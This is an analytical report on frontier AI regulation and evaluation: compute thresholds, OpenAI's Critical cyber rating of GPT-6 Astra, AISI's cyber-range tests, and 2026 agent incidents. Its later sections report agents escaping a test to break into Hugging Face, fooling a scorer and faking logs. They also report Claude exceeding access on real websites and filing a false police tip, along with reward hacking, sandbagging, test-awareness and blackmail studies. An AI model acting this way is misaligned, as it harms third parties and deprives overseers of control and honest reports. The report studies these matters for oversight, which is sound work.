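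A fixed legal threshold for training compute becomes cheaper to reach as computing costs fall. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. That excludes salaries and failed experiments, but a well-funded start-up could afford it. If chips become twice as fast at the same rent, the same run costs about $7 million.

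The technology investor David Sacks made this complaint in October 2026 about a draft federal bill from Anthropic that set its threshold at 10^25. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). "Most" is hard to believe, since most technology companies build on other people's models and never train a large one. He is right that the bill would cover more companies over time, though, and 10^25 is a low threshold for a law about the frontier in late 2026.

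Safety advocates criticized the same draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Both criticisms could be correct, because a bill can cover too many companies and still require too little of them.

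Whether a growing number of covered models is a problem depends on the law's purpose. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay small and notes that the original threshold was meant for a handful of systems. Keeping it small makes sense if the danger comes from novelty, because nobody yet knows what the newest models can do. But if a certain level of skill lets an amateur make a pathogen, the two-hundredth model to reach that level is as dangerous as the first, unless defences have improved. A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt that model just as the skill became common.

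The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition adjusts automatically and doesn't require a FLOP count. Its weakness is that a model can leave the category because its competitors improved.

A single compute threshold cannot address both the distillation and growth objections, because distilled models are a reason to lower it and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

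### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly reply that compute was only ever meant to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that what happens to those models should then depend on better evidence. After reviewing both critics and defenders, Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for screening but inadequate as a complete system of regulation. Even the researchers in that review who are sympathetic to thresholds also want capability tests and post-release monitoring.

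This reply works well against the objection that the threshold covers harmless models. A developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training can afford to run some tests and write a report, and in the EU it can argue that its model should not be in the regulated class. The reply works less well in California, where no further test follows the compute threshold and a model above it stays covered however weak it proves to be.

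A second test can't catch a dangerous model that the first one excluded. To cover such a model, a regulator needs a way to bring in models below the compute threshold, as the Commission can by designation. But the Commission wouldn't be notified of a small distilled model, so it would first have to learn about the model from the scientific panel, its own testing or an incident.

### Capability, revenue and spending

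The most direct alternative is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Such a definition would treat a distilled model and its teacher alike if they were equally dangerous.

If the legal test were a capability evaluation, lawmakers would have to decide which developers must run it. If every developer must, a university group with a small translation model has to pay for a bioweapons evaluation just to show that the model didn't need one. If only some must, lawmakers need a cheaper test to select them, and training compute is the obvious candidate. Evaluation results would also come late, since a developer can't finish testing before it has trained the model. They would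 depend on how hard the testers tried, and a company that preferred to stay outside the law would have little reason to try hard.

Besides benchmark results, *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists revenue, number of users, uses and number of parameters as alternatives to training compute. Lawmakers have mostly chosen revenue, which accountants already calculate and which protects small companies from rules written for large ones. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the model. It also misses companies that haven't started selling. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong essay, makes this point about a draft federal bill, citing Safe Superintelligence, the research company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

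Spending is a better measure than revenue for a laboratory that has no customers yet, because it already has to pay for chips and researchers. The July FRONTIER text includes spending but loses much of this advantage by requiring revenue as well. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would have the same duties as one that had spent $150 million. Letting either measure suffice would go too far, since a software company with $60 million in revenue and one modest frontier model would then count as large. Using spending alone to decide which developers count as large would fix the problem.

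Any test based on the developer's size would miss a ten-person company that downloads a powerful public model and trains it to find software flaws. The company has almost no revenue and has spent almost nothing, and its own training run may use a thousandth of the compute set by any legal threshold. A regulator could learn that the resulting model was dangerous only by testing it.

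## Measuring dangerous capability: the cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra

The largest AI developers already test their own models for dangerous skills, under safety frameworks that they write themselves. Under such a framework, the developer defines a category by a capability threshold, tests its models, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and applies that category's safeguards if it has. The category depends on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into training it.

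In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed in its highest category for cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later also tested the model and published its test conditions.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, an area must have a plausible route to severe harm and a capability that OpenAI can measure. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and it must not have been possible to cause in the same way with the tools available in 2021.

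The cyber thresholds refer to *exploits*, which are working methods of attacking software through a flaw in it. A *zero-day* exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
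| Critical | Without human help, it develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems; or, given only a "high level desired goal", it devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets | Safeguards during development as well; development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

These thresholds are harder to apply than a limit on training compute because someone has to judge whether a test result fits their wording. The framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many", and the two levels differ partly in whether a target is "hardened" or "reasonably hardened".

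OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

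### Classifying a model under uncertainty

OpenAI had expected its models to reach these levels. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that the company was planning as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity. Between August and November 2025, its models' best score on one set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76%. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

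On August 7, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the day before. OpenAI had not established that Astra was Critical, but it paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

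Anthropic had set the precedent in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule this out as it had done for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with better security for the weights and with filters aimed at weapons-related requests.

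The reasoning compares the costs of two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that safeguards would be expected to prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile when

pL > C.

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm, a probability above 0.5% is enough to justify them. Few evaluators could honestly say the chance was smaller than that. This is a good reason not to wait for proof. The drawback is that developers can rule out less with each generation of models, and a category that includes every new model no longer helps anyone decide which to examine first.

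Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026. The new version dropped a commitment to stop training unilaterally whenever Anthropic could not put the required protections in place, and relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. OpenAI also announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would extend its framework to cover safeguards throughout training, but in November it was still classifying models by the Critical threshold.

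### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification in less than four weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

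Irregular, an outside company that worked with OpenAI, saw a similar jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI erred on the side of caution in classing Astra as Critical, since a browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. It interpreted the rule about halting development more loosely. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks, but the pause followed an incident that did not involve Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

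By then OpenAI had judged its new safeguards good enough for both development and release. The framework allows development to continue once suitable safeguards exist. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided which safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders have to trust the company at each step or find independent evidence.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's early cyber tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that each involve a separate security problem. AISI has used a set of 95 since 2023. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest ones and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But puzzles are a poor imitation of an attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised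 them for their limited complexity and for leaving out most of the monitoring a defender would use.

The institute therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete a range. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

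In all these ranges, the designers had planted a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a range called Zero Energy that has no planted route. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and protections such as a dedicated computer for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. AISI told each model only to gain administrator control of the research section.

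| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version that OpenAI released in November, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

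Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true chance of success in each run were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be less than 5%. But all twelve runs took place on the same network, so they don't show on how many other networks it could succeed.

The Critical threshold requires "novel" strategies, so the models' methods matter. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

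### From the test to a real company

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. This is the right way to measure capability, since refusals would hide what the models can do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do today. Someone who asks the public version to break into a company faces a model trained to refuse, filters that look for misuse, and checks on their account. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy result is therefore most relevant to people whom the safeguards don't stop, such as a thief who steals the weights or a customer with approved access. It is also relevant to OpenAI's own staff, who sometimes run models with reduced safeguards to test them.

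Zero Energy's software could block some attacks automatically, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. A model could therefore carry on after a mistake that would have given it away to defenders. Fifteen hours is also long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. The test can't show whether Astra would have escaped detection at a bank with a round-the-clock security team. It is a closer match for a small firm where nobody checks alerts over the weekend.

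A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. The result shows more about what Astra can do inside a network than about how well it gets in. This weakens Zero Energy as evidence for the "end-to-end" part of the Critical threshold, more than AISI's endorsement of the rating suggests. OpenAI's own experiments don't have this flaw, but they involved individual programs rather than a whole company network. AISI plans to separate the two skills in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

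The missing first stage may not be much of an obstacle in practice. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Several smaller differences also made Zero Energy easier than a real target. Its software lacked the security updates issued since September, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network's small size could help or hinder an attacker, because there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The network had no cloud services and no real employees, so the result may not carry over to companies that rely on both.

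Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access or human help, and better supporting software or a larger budget might have improved their results. AISI therefore calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but a company with good defenders could still face less risk than the test suggests. Because the models worked alone, the test also could not measure how much they would help a human attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts making attacks much easier for malicious people as a risk in itself.

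### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

Solving Zero Energy proves that a model can do it under those conditions, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result shows that Sol is weaker than Astra when both get similar help, but a determined user might still be able to get Sol to solve it.

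Failures are also weak evidence because attackers can try again. Suppose that a model has a 25% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is

0.75^10 ≈ 6%,

so an evaluator who ran ten tests would occasionally see nothing but failures. An attacker who ran the same model ten times would succeed at least once 94% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, those ten attempts would come to $1,680.

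The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework requires evaluators who face this problem either to draw out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on what it could do.

Passing a test can also be misleading, mainly when the model has already seen the answers. This was OpenAI's concern about ExploitBench. It is less of a concern for Zero Energy, because AISI had never used the range before and had not planted a solution that could leak.

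The EU Code of Practice's duty to report elicitation therefore matters much more when a developer claims that its model is below a threshold than when the developer accepts the higher category.

### The same skill finds flaws for repair

The skills Astra used to solve Zero Energy are also useful to people who protect networks. A company could have Astra attack its own systems and then close the routes it found. OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra used in its tests, so the tests may also make the software safer.

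Developers have responded by giving defenders access first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners in critical industries. OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in August 2026 with 16 security vendors. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) and OpenAI's own announcement describe the access different users had when GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3.

| User | Access to Astra's cyber skills |
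|---|---|
| General public | Reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | Refuses a broader range of requests |
| A small group of testers, including the US government | The full version |
| Members of Daybreak Blue | Wider access for defensive work, after the first testers |

Another tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised offensive work, such as a security firm testing its client's defences. OpenAI also offered $1 billion in credits to water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks, starting in the United States. All these users have the same underlying model, so their rights differ because of who they are and what they want to do, not because of the model's capability.

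Defenders are finding more flaws than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in one month. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

After each flaw is found, a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to check the report, write a fix and make sure that it doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix. A hospital can't let an agent restart its computers during an operation, but an attacker doesn't care what breaks. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

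On November 3, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These attacks did not require anything close to Astra's abilities, as the attackers mostly used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

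### Limiting capability or limiting access

A developer that wants to limit the capability itself can stop training, leave certain material out of the training data, or try to train the skill away afterwards. The main argument for doing so is that people can get around access controls. Members of a Discord group reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access, according to the same blog post on Astra. Illegal resellers also provide a way around the controls. In OpenAI's tests, a refusal rate of 91.5% still left 8.5% of requests that the model did not refuse, though filters and account monitoring might still have caught them. Rules about customers also don't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

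Limiting capability is difficult because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A model that understands a flaw well enough to fix it usually understands how someone could exploit it. Removing that knowledge would also deny it to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, and other developers would probably build the capability anyway. In AISI's tests in 2025, models with openly published weights trailed the most advanced ones by 6 to 10 months, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. The institute cautions that this pattern may not hold for the larger jumps since then. If it does, a single developer that held back would delay the danger by months at most.

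The case for limiting access is that defenders can use those months to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and urges governments to help organisations strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools. A company can also withdraw access from a customer who misuses the model, but it can't recall published weights.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the access, and it also decides who counts as a defender. A fix to widely used software helps everyone who installs it. But a hospital outside the United States with a badly configured network can't solve that problem with someone else's patch. It needs someone to examine its network, and it may have to wait for access while American utilities receive credits.

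Limiting access is still a better policy than stopping development for a skill with this much defensive value, provided that governments and companies put as much effort into fixing vulnerabilities as into finding them. The argument for stopping development is strongest when a developer can't contain a model inside its own laboratory, because vetting customers doesn't reduce that risk.

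## Describing behaviour: the agent incidents of 2026 and measured cheating rates

AISI's test showed that GPT-6 Astra can take over a company network when someone tells it to. Capability tests like this one don't measure behaviour, such as how often Astra would attack a network that nobody had told it to attack.

Evidence about behaviour comes from incidents, which show in detail what a system did on one occasion, and from measured rates, which show how often a system does something under conditions a tester chose.

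### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

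In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the exploit worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to isolate them from one another. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a prototype not intended for release.

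ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, though they had not intended this. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

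Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. Much of the activity on the board then went into finding ways to fool the scorer. The agents searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

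The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning the models wrote before they acted. In it, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined because it would help the other agents on the board. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% faked part of a log. In the cases the investigators saw, the fakes were small tests, and the stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. Written reasoning is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it may leave out part of what caused the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they helped one another so readily.

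How common the misbehaviour looks depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them, which suggests a rare fault. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began to grow rapidly, more than 90% joined in. This suggests that almost any copy of these models would have joined once it reached the board.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They couldn't run experiments on the internal model. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. These limits weaken the report's explanation of the attack more than its account of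 the basic facts, which OpenAI has largely published itself. The agreed scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which a regulator would need to know to classify the model.

### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company had found in tests and in its own staff's use of Claude. Claude had

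- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- reached data that a site had restricted to paying or authorised users;
- got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was an invented tip sent to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

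Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Anthropic had reported more serious incidents in July and September. Claude's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts four such cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic remains most concerned about the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen third parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems, according to SecurityWeek.

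Four cases in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million, but that figure is useless as a behaviour rate because Claude presumably didn't mistake a real target for a simulated one in nearly all of those transcripts. A useful rate would count only the runs in which Claude made that mistake.

Collections of incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 unverified user reports, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. A widely used agent can collect more complaints than a rarely used one even if it is safer. NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' mileage for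 the same reason.

### How Gray Swan measures cheating

To measure a rate, a tester has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as misbehaviour and run each model many times. The security start-up Gray Swan measures rates of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats so that it appears to have completed a task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, includes 20 models in this test. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

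Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists what counts as cheating: interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by a method that defeats its purpose, or doing something that is off limits. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

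For each of 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which a model cheated, then averages the 25 results. The table gives some of its scores, including several that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) also reported.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
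| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a model's developer doesn't always indicate its rate. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

If customers gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks and it cheated on 0.8% of them, there would be 8,000 cases of cheating. For Gemini 3.8 Flash there would be 628,000. These estimates hold only if the customers' tasks resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, in the same proportions. Gray Swan's score is

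R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₅) / 25,

where each r is the cheating rate in one scenario. A customer's own rate is a weighted average,

R′ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₅r₂₅,

where each w is the share of the customer's tasks that resemble that scenario, and the shares add up to 1. A score of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario. It could also mean that the model cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work consisted entirely of tasks like that one would then get 200,000 cases in a million tasks.

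The rate in ordinary use could just as easily be much lower, because a test of cheating has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and many office tasks offer little opportunity or reason to. But other workplaces may contain temptations that Gray Swan did not think of.

### How many runs are enough?

Even on the test scenarios, a low rate is uncertain because it depends on very few events. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. There must have been more than 125 runs, which is the total for one variant per scenario. With 125 runs, a single cheat would give a rate of 0.8% and every model's score would be a multiple of 0.8%, but the reported 1.1% is not.

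If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 8 of 1,000 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 0.35% to 1.6%. That range includes GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%, so the results would be weak evidence that Astra cheats less often than Sol. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% would be too large to attribute to chance.

A perfect record also leaves some doubt. If a model's true cheating rate is p, its chance of getting through n runs without cheating is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

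p ≈ 3/n.

A model with no failures in 1,000 runs may therefore still cheat in as many as 0.3% of cases, or 3,000 times in a million tasks. A tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. The formula assumes that the runs are independent samples of the work the model will do. Repeating the storage task a thousand times would give a precise rate for that task but almost no information about how the model handles invoices.

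Measured cheating rates also depend on how much cheating testers detect. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search old test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case. It describes the resulting figures as what its tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model's behaviour. If a tool finds 80% of cheating cases, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 0.8%. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for detection. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

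Rates from different sources may not even count the same thing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of destructive actions of 18% to 25% in a stress test that started the model off with text the testers had supplied. The same notes report that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of "completions". These are different behaviours, and a completion is a single response, not a whole task. If an agent needs 500 completions to finish a task and each carries an independent 0.01% risk, the risk for the task is

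1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9%.

The 0.01% figure for Mythos Preview and Gray Swan's 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra can't support any ranking of the two models, so the 80-fold difference doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better behaved.

### Models that recognise a test

Behaviour in a test may also differ from behaviour in use because the model can tell them apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, so the problem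 may be worse when testing agents. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at this.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which Claude read a simulated company's emails, offers some evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) sorted the responses of Claude Opus 4 by what the model had written about its situation. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail. Even so, a difference that large is a good reason not to treat a low rate in an obviously artificial test as a forecast of the model's behaviour in real use.

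The incidents that Anthropic reported in July and September show the opposite danger, that a model may treat real systems as part of a test and do damage that it would otherwise avoid. Claude attacked real systems that its instructions had described as simulated. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of its task. More realistic tests would help with models that look safer than they are because they behave well only when they suspect a test. But such tests could make the opposite danger worse, because models would have more reason to suspect that a real network was another simulation.

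The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) also questioned what deliberately constructed scenarios can prove. It described a test in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. Both points are fair. One contrived scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, which may be enough to justify a new safeguard, but it can't show how common the behaviour is.

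### Agents in teams

Most published rates describe agents working alone, but companies increasingly use them in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied software and consulting tasks and attributed much of the difference between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

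Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied its contents.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with an empty record and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
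| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| The same, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, next to one that cheated | 44% |
| Other agents in the same networks | 2% |

Unlike the blackmail figures, these differences are evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. They also make the Hugging Face attack easier to understand. Agents that reached the message board found hundreds of others already sharing ways to cheat, and nearly all the agents active there joined in. The comparison is loose, since breaking into a company is much worse than gaming a programming test, but in both cases agents mostly followed what others were doing.

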